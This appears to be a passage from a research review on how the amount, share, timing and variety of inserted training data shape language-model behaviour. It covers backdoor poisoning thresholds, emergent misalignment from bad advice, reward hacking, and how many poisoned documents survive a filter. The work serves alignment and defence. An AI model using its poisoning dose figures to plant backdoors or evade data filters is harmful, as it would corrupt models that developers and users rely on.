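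Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number of bad examples, their share of the dataset and their share of the examples on the same subject all rose together. A threshold of 25% could mean that 1,500 bad examples are enough in any dataset, that a quarter of all examples must be bad, or that there must be one bad example for every three good ones on the same subject. Keeping the 1,500 bad examples and adding up to 50,000 good ones on that subject would test the first possibility. Adding 50,000 examples on unrelated subjects instead would show whether good examples matter because they compete with the bad ones or only because they reduce the bad ones' share of the dataset.

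Fine-tuning can quickly reverse the change. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health information, a misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. But a large dose of aligned documents earlier in training offers little protection against later harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. All of them became misaligned, including the one that had trained on 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, and no pretraining mix made models consistently more resistant than the others.

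Counting bad examples also assumes they are equally potent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour, to find the examples that contribute most to misalignment. If a small part of a dataset causes most of the misalignment, 1,500 examples from one source could be a much stronger dose than 1,500 from another.

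### A thousandfold range of doses

Later work on alignment midtraining, which is meant to influence what a model learns from subsequent fine-tuning, has varied the dose more widely. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

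Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers mixed every dose with an equal amount of ordinary text, so the count varied while the share stayed at one half.

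After midtraining and general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time with 190 million tokens of charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time with the same amount of profit documents.

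For models with at least 12 billion parameters, larger doses generally strengthened the effect, but only weakly. The 4-billion-parameter model did not respond at 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens, so a share of one half was not enough by itself. This resembles the finding that larger models need fewer examples to learn a backdoor, although the small model might have responded to an untested dose. Baines and colleagues trained only one model in most conditions, so small differences between doses are hard to interpret.

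A few contrary examples in fine-tuning undid most of the effect. When 164 of the 8,192 decisions favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter in 13% of cases, down from 90%. Conversely, 164 decisions favouring the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. Each example had 300 to 1,200 tokens, so 164 of them came to at most about 200,000 tokens, or a thousandth of the midtraining dose.

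These examples were only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were 100% of the examples that distinguished between the two motives. The other 8,028 were equally consistent with both. This may explain why 2% was enough here, while incorrect examples had to reach at least 25% in the emergent misalignment experiment, where the remaining examples gave correct answers. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison, but we would expect this difference if other examples weaken the effect only when they support a competing behavior.

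Fine-tuning examples also affected behaviour far more per token than midtraining documents, partly because they came later and matched the format of the test. Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared even when the conflicting fine-tuning examples were evenly balanced, with 10% of decisions favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit.

The charter-trained model still endorsed the charter in conversation after fine-tuning shifted its decisions towards profit. A test consisting only of questions about its principles would not have revealed this change.

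Baines and colleagues also trained models on seven charter rules in midtraining but demonstrated only five in fine-tuning. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two rules with the same number of tokens of general description. Token count was therefore an incomplete measure of dose, as it was for the fiction in the earlier experiment.

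### Model size and the number of corrective examples

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning data is used to correct different faults. AI agents developed 1,601 methods for correcting faults such as hallucination and social bias, and the study recovered the training-set size for 1,449 of them. Methods against hallucination used about ten times as many examples as those against social bias. For a given fault, methods with more data did not generally score better. These results suggest that no single number of examples suits every disposition. They don't show that adding data to a fixed method would be useless, because the methods also differed in many other ways.

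In a pilot with Qwen2.5 models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to bring each of several risks down to a target level. It reports a burden that scales as model size to the power 0.48 for risky dispositions and −0.05 for truthfulness, and concludes that scale helps with both. By its definition, scale helps when the computation required grows more slowly than model size. The exponents must therefore describe computation rather than the number of examples, because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model.

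If the compute needed per example is proportional to model size, the number of examples needed falls roughly as size to the power −0.52 for risky dispositions and −1.05 for truthfulness. A model ten times as large would then need about a third as many examples to correct a risky disposition, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.5 in the dose equation. At 20 training tokens per parameter, an effect that strong could hide a dose exponent *a* of 0.5.

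The estimate comes from correcting finished base or instruction-tuned models, so it may not apply to documents mixed into pretraining. The truthfulness figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the reported exponent of −0.39 to 0.22, compared with 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions. The fitted slopes also rose with model size, so the saving could be smaller for models larger than those in the pilot.

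## Batches, learning rate and later training

A count of examples is a good measure of dose only if each example changes the model by about the same amount. The size of that change depends on the training settings and on the text that comes before and after. Souly and colleagues varied several of these conditions in smaller tests alongside their main experiments. Changing the learning rate affected the required number of examples far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did.

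### Packing inserted text into batches

A model adjusts its weights once per batch, using the gradient (the direction of change that would reduce the loss fastest) averaged over all the sequences in the batch. In the Pythia runs, where the overall insertion rate made little difference at equal counts, each batch held 1,024 sequences. Souly and colleagues also separately varied the two factors that determine the rate, which are the share of inserted sequences in a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

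At a given density of inserted sequences within a batch, the model needed about the same number of them whether the batches containing them came in a row or had four clean batches between them. It needed more inserted sequences when they were packed more densely, so denser batches took only slightly fewer training steps. If the count alone determined success, training with batches that were 50% inserted text would have taken a fifth as many steps as training with batches at 10%.

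Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on inserted text, as well as a certain number of samples. A thousand inserted sequences are spread over about ten batches if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%. The number of steps may matter because similar examples in one batch have similar gradients, so extra ones change the average little, whereas examples in successive batches each act on a model that the previous ones have changed. Common optimisers also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so putting five times as many inserted examples in a batch does not make the step five times as large.

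The hypothesis is untested. One test would be to split each dense batch into several smaller updates, lower the learning rate to match, and see whether fewer inserted sequences are enough.

Souly and colleagues saw the effect only when a batch contained many inserted samples, a density they don't expect in a realistic attack. But developers can easily reach such densities. Synthetic documents made up half of the text in the continued pretraining by Tice and colleagues. Once every batch contains inserted text, adding more documents within the same number of steps can only raise the density, so the extra documents may have less effect than the first ones.

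### The learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers multiply its default learning rate. Souly and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples in total and one example per batch. The number of inserted examples needed for 80% success at language switching fell from 90 at the lowest multiplier to 20 at the highest.

If the effect depended only on the count times the learning rate, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate would have cut the required count from 90 to about 6. The required count actually fell 4.5-fold, which is closer to the square root of the increase. This estimate is rough because it uses only the two endpoints and the tested counts were ten apart. In Llama runs with 10,000 examples, lower learning rates also required more inserted examples.

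By comparison, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples changed the requirement by at most a factor of 1.8. An experimenter who enlarges a corpus and lowers the learning rate at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of the lower learning rate for dilution. Likewise, if two papers used different learning rates, finding that one behaviour needs 50 examples and another needs 200 may reveal little about the behaviours.

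### Where in training the text appears

In their main fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues shuffled the inserted examples among the clean ones. In further Llama runs with a constant learning rate, they put all the inserted examples, together with the matching refusals, at either the start or the end. Examples at the end worked well when there were at least 100, but 20 were not enough. At the start, 20 were enough, which is surprising because thousands of clean examples followed them.

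The two orders differ only in whether the harmless instructions come before or after the inserted examples. Souly and colleagues infer that this harmless training makes the behaviour harder to learn but does not fully remove it once learned. Their other runs support the first part of that inference, because fewer inserted examples at the end were enough to teach the behaviour when there were 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000. They have no good explanation for why harmless training should have this effect.

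The result with 20 examples is not very secure. According to a chart caption in the same paper, insertion at the start was mostly ineffective, and a longer run of clean examples afterwards removed the behaviour almost entirely. Still, clean data clearly mattered more in these runs than in the shuffled ones. The near-constant count was found with inserted examples spread throughout training.

When the learning rate decreased linearly, shuffled examples worked about as well as before, but examples placed at the end became much less effective. If the rate falls to zero, and 100 inserted examples and their 100 refusals come last in a set of 10,000, they occupy the final 2% of training, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value.

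Pretraining runs usually lower the learning rate too, so the same problem can arise for documents that a developer saves for the end. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, analyse it for AdamW, the standard optimiser in language-model pretraining. AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η and a constant λ called weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, in which update *i* of *T* has

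**weight = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)**

The first factor is small when the learning rate is low, which reduces the weight of text at the very end of training. The others are all slightly below one, so their product is smaller for earlier updates. If ηλ stays at 0.0001, for example, an update made 10,000 steps before the end has about 37% of the last one's weight. Bergsma and colleagues found that early updates lose influence even faster than this, because later training changes the model for which they were computed.

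Researchers tested the effect of where code-rich text appears in training, using 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens. In each run, 5 billion tokens of this text replaced a different tenth of the ordinary data, so its count and share were the same in every run. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code-rich text was just before the drop. In continued pretraining of a 3.9-billion-parameter model, where the learning rate fell to zero, the inserted text worked better in the middle of the stage than at the end.

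*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, putting all the special data last is best if the learning rate is constant, but may not be if the rate falls steeply. In the paper's experiments, the best schedules began to lower the rate only after the special data had entered the mix.

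*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where late data helped under one learning-rate schedule but not another. The model's developers increased the proportion of curated text in the last 10% of training. This improved benchmark scores when the learning rate had stayed constant until that point and then fell. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, scores were slightly worse than without the extra curated text. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

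Tice and colleagues obtained a strong base-model result from late insertion, but these three papers are a reason not to assume that inserting text last is generally better. All three measured loss or benchmark scores, though, and a disposition may respond differently.

### How much training came before

Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches made up entirely of inserted text. At a single low learning rate, they found no sign that a model becomes harder to change after more training. When they restored the original, higher rates for the earlier checkpoints, the model needed roughly the same number of batches, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

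Evidence is mixed on whether models learn facts less well later in pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented entities into the training of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family. Each exposure produced about the same immediate gain after 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Yet in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), models from the last stages of pretraining learned new facts least well. After a single exposure, the final-stage models ended up assigning the fact a lower probability than they had at the start.

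The two findings may be compatible. The second study's measure includes forgetting during the rest of training, while the first study's measure of immediate gain does not. Late checkpoints could learn as readily from each exposure as early ones and still retain less by the end of training.

### Creating a behaviour and making it last

A dose that creates a behaviour may not be enough to make it last. Souly and colleagues trained Llama on the inserted examples first and then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many inserted examples the model had trained on. The same kind of harmless data had made little difference when shuffled with the inserted examples.

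Suppose a dataset has 100 inserted examples and 10,000 clean ones. If they are shuffled, the model trains on about 100 clean examples between one inserted example and the next, and about as many after the last. If the inserted examples come first, all 10,000 clean ones follow. In a shuffled run, whenever clean training weakens the behaviour, the next inserted example counteracts the weakening. After the last inserted example, nothing counteracts it, so clean training can move the weights away from the behaviour even if no clean example contradicts it.

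In experiments on invented facts, Chang and colleagues inserted a passage every 100 training steps, ten times in all. The probability of the correct answer jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next. After the last exposure, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the time since that exposure removed about the same fraction of the original gain.

This pattern could help explain why the required count rises so slowly with corpus size in shuffled data. A corpus ten times as large makes the gaps between inserted documents ten times as long, but under logarithmic forgetting the model forgets only modestly more in each gap. However, Chang and colleagues argue that the model will never learn a fact if the gaps are so long that the whole gain from one exposure disappears before the next. The inserted documents would then need a minimum frequency, and the required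 count would grow in proportion to the corpus. They estimated the maximum gap by extrapolating the forgetting curves, so its exact length is uncertain.

The limit also depends on batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot faster. The estimated number of training tokens before the gain disappeared was dozens of times smaller. A lower learning rate had the opposite effects, so a falling rate weakens late insertions but also slows the forgetting of what the model has already learned.

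In the *Hubble* experiments, the timing of inserted text during pretraining affected how much a model memorised, even though the text's count and share of the corpus stayed the same. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the same material in different quarters of the run. The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorised more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout.

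The backdoor in Pythia was more durable. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly complete model on five batches of inserted text and then continued with clean pretraining data. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, roughly logarithmically. Other patterns of insertion produced near-perfect success at first, but the behaviour then faded at different speeds. The success rate for one pattern initially fell faster than for another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after insertion would have ranked them wrongly. With only three patterns to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which features make a behaviour last.

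Clean training also made the backdoor more selective. Just after the backdoor was inserted, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. These errors soon became rare, while the response to the real trigger persisted.

Examples that directly oppose a learned behaviour weaken it much faster than unrelated ones. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned a backdoor, switching to German, from 90 and 180 inserted examples, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and 100 brought it below 30%. The models had learned the backdoor even though the original datasets contained more than 9,800 clean examples, all with English questions. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not general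 instruction training came first.

Fine-tuning does not always remove what a model learns in pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that their most effective backdoor remained almost unchanged from supervised fine-tuning through reinforcement learning, while a different kind of inserted document left a much weaker backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that changing the model that wrote the inserted examples affected how well a backdoor survived further training, but not how readily the target model learned it.

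The dose needed for a lasting effect therefore has to be stated together with the later training the effect must survive. In some cases, no dose may be enough. In Llama, adding more early examples did not prevent later training from removing their effect. Similarly, larger doses of company preferences left little extra effect after fine-tuning in the biggest models Graf and colleagues tested.

### Repeated and varied documents

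A dose of 1,000 documents could mean 1,000 different texts or 10 texts repeated 100 times each. Chang and colleagues compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases. The copies produced larger immediate gains, even on reworded questions, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the experiment, about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the gains from the two sets were similar.

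In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of paraphrasing documents over repeating them depends on batch size. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases, with ordinary text filling the rest of each batch. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 sequences per batch, repeating the originals helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance on questions requiring inference fell sharply. With nine paraphrases of each document in rotation, performance improved until about 40 exposures. At 256 sequences per batch, repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on these questions, probably because the additional ordinary text also prevented overfitting.

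Rewriting the documents in different forms helped more consistently. Lee and colleagues turned each one into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy after 100 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch. Every trained model received the same number of tokens about the documents.

| Inserted text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
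| None (starting checkpoint) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

On inference questions, 100 exposures to the originals added less than one percentage point, while the same number of tokens of rewritten text added almost ten. The choice of text mattered far more here than any plausible error in counting tokens. Even recall of facts stated in the originals improved when the model saw the originals less often. However, the 1-billion-parameter model gained little from rewrites, so an experiment on a small model might not show the advantage.

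*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a related weakness of repetition. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on one repeated statement of a fact often gave approximately right answers to questions that required applying it, but did worse under strict marking than models trained on varied examples. In *Hubble*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrased biographies recalled personal details from a name alone better than one trained on exact copies.

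The distance between repetitions also matters. A model processes text in windows of limited length, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) found that repeating a passage exactly within one window was harmful, while restating it was helpful. Both effects were much weaker when the two passages were in separate windows. When an exact copy is in the same window, the model can predict the second passage by copying the first, so it learns little about the content.

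More variety does not help indefinitely. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on facts about companies began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. That figure applies to rewordings of single facts, whereas a disposition has to carry over to many kinds of situation. Sutradhar and Roger found that new facts helped more than new documents about the same facts, which suggests that a disposition would keep benefiting from variety well past that point.

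Even distinct documents can differ in their effect. Slocum and colleagues used a language model to revise their synthetic documents, changing one feature at a time. Belief in the implanted claim depended mainly on whether the documents were consistent and directly reinforced the claim. Realism mattered much less, and replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, particularly when the trained model was later given highly technical text about the claim.

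## Budgeting inserted alignment data

A developer adding alignment documents to a training run has to choose an amount without knowing the dose exponent. For the largest corpora, budgets based on a fixed count and a fixed share differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Three rules for the same corpus

The table below compares three rules. The first inserts 500 million tokens, the smallest dose Tice and colleagues tested, regardless of corpus size. The second inserts 1% of the corpus, the share they used throughout training. The third uses a dose exponent of 0.5, starting from 500 million tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus. The 0.5 is illustrative, because no experiment has measured the exponent for a disposition. The 5.9-trillion-token row matches the size of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, as its developers reported in 2025.

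| Corpus (tokens) | Fixed 500 million tokens | Dose exponent 0.5 | Fixed 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 500 million (50%) | 22 million (2.2%) | 10 million |
| 500 billion | 500 million (0.1%) | 500 million (0.1%) | 5 billion |
| 5.9 trillion | 500 million (0.0085%) | 1.7 billion (0.029%) | 59 billion |
| 15 trillion | 500 million (0.0033%) | 2.7 billion (0.018%) | 150 billion |

At 736 tokens per document, the three budgets for 15 trillion tokens come to about 680,000, 3.7 million and 204 million documents. In the smallest corpus, which has one billion tokens, the fixed count of 680,000 documents would take up about half the tokens. That proportion is reasonable for a short final stage of training, but a model pretrained from scratch on that mix would learn little about anything else.

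At 15 trillion tokens, the 1% rule requires 300 times as much text as the fixed count. Growth in the corpus accounts for a factor of 30. The other factor of ten comes from the starting doses, because 1% of 500 billion tokens is already ten times 500 million. Both doses changed the behaviour of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, so even a developer who is sure that a fixed share is necessary could equally well choose 0.1%, which would give 15 billion tokens.

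A given share of a late training stage takes much less text than the same share of a whole corpus. One percent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is 1 billion tokens, while 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion. In a final stage of 1 billion tokens, 500 million tokens would be half of the text. If the share within a late stage is what matters, a developer can reach even a high share with a small total.

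The dose that works in the final stage might still have to grow with the size of the corpus that came before. By that stage, the model has already learned from the competing documents in pretraining, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The good results from late insertion do not rule this out, since recency could also explain them.

### What inserted text displaces

Whether inserted text works may depend on reaching a minimum number of documents, which competing documents may raise. The inserted text's share of the corpus determines how much ordinary text it displaces if the length of training stays the same. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 500 million inserted tokens displace one token in 30,000. Inserting 150 billion tokens displaces about 120 million web pages of average length. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives that average as 1,243 tokens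 for DCLM, the web corpus that Tice and colleagues used.

The token count of inserted data can understate how much other text it displaces. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* prepared short first-person reflections for 51.4 million web documents, with an average of 53 tokens per reflection. Each document had a 2,048-token training window to itself but averaged only 1,041 tokens. The average window therefore had about 950 tokens of padding, nearly 18 times the length of the average reflection. Packing several documents into each window would have used that space for other text.

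Tice and colleagues provide some evidence about whether inserting alignment data weakens a model's abilities. They tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and the handling of individual characters. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Where the documents appeared | Inserted tokens | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Aligned documents, filtered corpus |
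|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Continued pretraining | 500 million | 47 | 49 | 48 |

On the unfiltered corpus, the models with aligned documents averaged 2 to 4 points below the model with none. The largest dose had the largest drop, so the drop may increase with dose. However, misaligned documents inserted in continued pretraining caused no drop, though they took up the same amount of space at the same stage. On the filtered corpus, aligned documents lowered the average by at most a point.

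The losses on individual benchmarks are not consistent across conditions either. With aligned documents throughout training, scores fell by 11 points on both school science questions (ARC-Easy) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). When the same kind of documents went into the filtered corpus, both scores held steady, but the score on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) fell by 11 points. Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance, but differences like these suggest that the variation is large.

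Displacement is also unlikely to explain a 4-point drop. Filtering replaced 46.5 billion tokens of web text, about nine times the amount of synthetic text in pretraining, with repeats, and the average fell by only one point. Tice and colleagues also list the synthetic text as an addition to the full 500 billion tokens of web text, in which case it displaced nothing during pretraining. They suggest that reshuffling the data may have contributed to the drop. They also suggest that the developers of DCLM may have tuned that corpus on four of the seven benchmarks, so almost any addition would move it away from its best mix.

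These results can't be used to estimate how the drop in performance grows with dose, because the two doses differed in both count and share and entered training at different stages. Estimating this would require several runs at each of several shares, and a comparison model trained on the same amount of neutral synthetic text. Without that comparison, a drop could come from the subject of the documents, their machine-written style or the loss of ordinary text.

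### The price of writing and checking

Writing the documents is cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly 1 billion synthetic tokens, using discounted batch services from OpenAI and Google. At that price, 500 million tokens would cost $250 and 150 billion would cost $75,000. They estimate that training one 6.9-billion-parameter model, including post-training, cost about $35,000. The 5.5 billion tokens in their largest dose would have added about $2,750, or 8%, to that cost.

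Writing the data takes a smaller share of the compute budget when the model being trained is larger. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) estimates that writing a token takes about two floating-point operations per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes six per parameter of the trained model. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, writing a token therefore takes about 1.5 times as much computation as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the ratio is about 0.15. Prompts and rejected drafts add to the computation needed for writing.

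Judging synthetic data can cost far more than generating it. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares sources of post-training data, generating one dataset of helpful responses cost $15.56, while judging the 105,882 pairs of responses that survived filtering cost $1,052.67. For a dataset of summaries, generation cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78. The judge was a larger model than the generator and produced more than 12,000 tokens for each pair.

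These prices come to one to two cents per pair. If judging a document cost the same, checking 680,000 documents would cost about $7,000 to $13,000, and checking 204 million would cost $2 million to $4 million. Judging an article may not cost the same as judging a pair of responses, and a developer could save money by checking a sample or using a small classifier. Even so, a budget that covers only writing the documents could be too low by a factor of 50.

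Rejected documents affect the budget less. Baines and colleagues had a model revise each draft once, then had another model judge whether the document stated the intended rule correctly, covered its assigned topic, reasoned correctly, invented no extra rules and could stand alone. After this review and automatic checks for short, copied or near-duplicate text, 81% of documents remained in one batch and 76% in another. A developer with similar losses would have to write about 1.3 drafts for each document kept, or about 268 million drafts for 204 million accepted documents at the lower rate.

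### How many different documents a developer can write

Published collections of synthetic alignment documents are small compared with what the 1% rule would require for a large corpus. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, describes about 56,000 documents set in a world where AI developers regard reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as helpful for alignment research. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, but they failed. Another set in the study had about 19,000 documents. Each set was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

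| Collection | Documents | Tokens | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | 7.5 million | 5.5 billion | 736 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections | 51.4 million | 2.75 billion | 53 |
| Baines and colleagues, largest charter set | 180,000 | 250 million | 1,390 |
| *Shallow Beliefs*, larger set | 56,000 | 200 million | 3,600 |
| *Shallow Beliefs*, smaller set | 19,000 | 59 million | 3,100 |

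The 150 billion tokens of the 1% rule would be 27 times the size of the largest of these collections. Some published doses also count the same text more than once. Baines and colleagues' largest dose, 1 billion tokens, and their 190-million-token dose contained 250 million and 47.5 million tokens of text, respectively, each repeated four times in training.

A developer could write 150 billion tokens, but many of the documents might be near-copies of each other. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), which trains a model to write new documents from existing ones, identifies two sources of variety: the range of seed documents the generator starts from and how much its output varies for a given seed. More computing time can draw more samples from each seed, but it cannot produce new ideas once the generator has exhausted that seed.

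Baines and colleagues planned their documents on a grid of 36 subject areas and 68 document types, such as incident reports and meeting minutes. With 24 components of the charter to cover, there were 58,752 possible combinations. Their largest set contains about three documents per combination. They discarded documents that shared too many five-character sequences with another document. A later search of part of the collection, using a looser definition of what counts as different, found no near-duplicates.

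To reach 204 million documents, the same grid would need about 3,500 per combination, and finding no duplicates with three per combination is weak evidence that there would be none with 3,500. The test also compares wording, so it would pass two memos that make the same point in different words. A model may gain little from the second memo, even though no duplicate filter would remove it.

Tice and colleagues wrote much more per seed, averaging 2,815 aligned documents for each of 2,671 scenarios. To increase variety, they used several generators, many document formats and different amounts of reasoning before writing. Extending this collection to 204 million documents would take either about 76,000 documents per scenario or about 72,000 scenarios with the original number of documents each. Adding scenarios would probably work better, because Sutradhar and Roger gained much more from new facts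 than from new documents about the same facts.

Seeds can run out even in a broad field. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* describes rewriting medical text in several styles, which yielded about 5 billion tokens, but the longest planned run needed 7.5 billion tokens of unique text. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoid this limit by using the training corpus as the source of seeds. Each reflection belongs to a different web document, so the supply grows with the corpus. However, a short comment on a web page may teach a model less than an article about how an AI should behave.

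A developer can add inserted documents after deduplicating the rest of the corpus, so that deduplication doesn't remove them. This keeps near-copies in the data but doesn't make them more useful. If the near-copies act like repeated text, the document count overstates the variety of the dose.

When the token budget is small, the order in which a developer adds documents can help. Baines and colleagues built each larger dataset by adding to the next smaller one, and they included every component of the charter in even the smallest. They reached the full range of document types later, at about 12.5 million tokens. A developer who covers one subject at a time could add the same number of tokens and leave most of the intended behaviour uncovered.

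### Choosing a dose without knowing the exponent

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $10 million if computation cost the same as it did for Tice and colleagues. A 1% dose of alignment text, or 150 billion tokens, would cost $75,000 to write, and extending the run to train on it would cost about $96,000. Together these would add about $170,000, or 1.7%, before any checking. The 500-million-token dose would add less than $1,000.

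If the developer assumes that a fixed count is enough but the disposition needs a fixed share, the inserted text will be too diluted, at one-thirtieth of the share it would have in a 500-billion-token corpus. The effect could be too weak to notice. The cost of this mistake depends on whether the developer can correct it later. A final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them alignment documents, would add less than $1,000 in computation, so the mistake hardly matters if that works. If the disposition has to develop early in training, the developer must repeat a $10 million run or accept a model without the disposition.

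The opposite mistake is to insert 150 billion tokens when 500 million would have been enough. This wastes about $170,000, or several million dollars if the developer uses a model to check every document. The trained model may also lose some ability, but the benchmark results are too noisy to estimate how much. For a commercial model, a real loss of 2 to 4 points could matter more than the money.

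A simple comparison brings these together. Let *p* be the probability that the small dose fails, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the extra cost of the large dose. If the large dose would prevent the failure, it is worth buying when

**p × L > C**

With *C* at $170,000 and *L* at $10 million, the large dose pays for itself if the small one has more than a 1.7% chance of failing. If a final stage can repair the failure for $1,000, the large dose is never worth its price. The developer's decision depends more on whether late repair works than on the exact probability that a share is necessary. This reasoning assumes that the developer detects the failure, and a test of stated principles alone might miss it.

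An intermediate dose of 15 billion tokens is a cheap hedge, since writing and training on it would cost about $17,000, less than 0.2% of the run's cost. It matches the 0.1% share of the smaller tested dose and is more than five times what an exponent of 0.5 would require. It would fail only if the disposition requires a share above 0.1%, or if the developer cannot write 20 million documents that are different enough to be useful.

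### Harmful documents that survive a filter

The same uncertainty affects developers who want to keep a behaviour out of a model. Suppose an attacker has placed 25,000 documents that all teach one backdoor in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. At 1,680 tokens each, they make up 0.016% of the corpus. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves 250 documents, or about 0.00016% of the corpus.

Those 250 documents would still be enough for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. The filter would have to remove at least 99.6% of the documents to leave no more than 100, which was too few in their tests. If the behaviour instead required a 0.001% share of the corpus, the original filter would have been more than sufficient.

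The difference grows with the corpus. If harmful documents make up a constant proportion of the web, their number is proportional to the number of training tokens *N*, while the dose they must reach grows as *N* to the power *a*. The largest proportion that a filter can safely miss then changes as

**tolerable miss rate ∝ N^(a − 1)**

When a corpus grows from 500 billion to 15 trillion tokens, an exponent of 1 leaves the tolerable miss rate unchanged. An exponent of 0.5 cuts it by a factor of 5.5, and an exponent of 0 cuts it by a factor of 30. In those two cases, a filter that was good enough for the smaller corpus could fail on the larger one even if its accuracy stayed the same.

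This argument applies most directly to coordinated documents that share a trigger. Ordinary harmful text covers many different behaviours, so 250 leftover documents on assorted subjects are not a dose of 250 for any one of them. They also compete with the rest of the corpus. If a corpus has 1 million documents that favour dishonesty and 9 million that favour honesty in the same contexts, removing 99% of the first group lowers its share of the two groups combined from 10% to about 0.1%. Such a filter could be very effective against a disposition that depends on this share, even though 10,000 documents that favour dishonesty remain.

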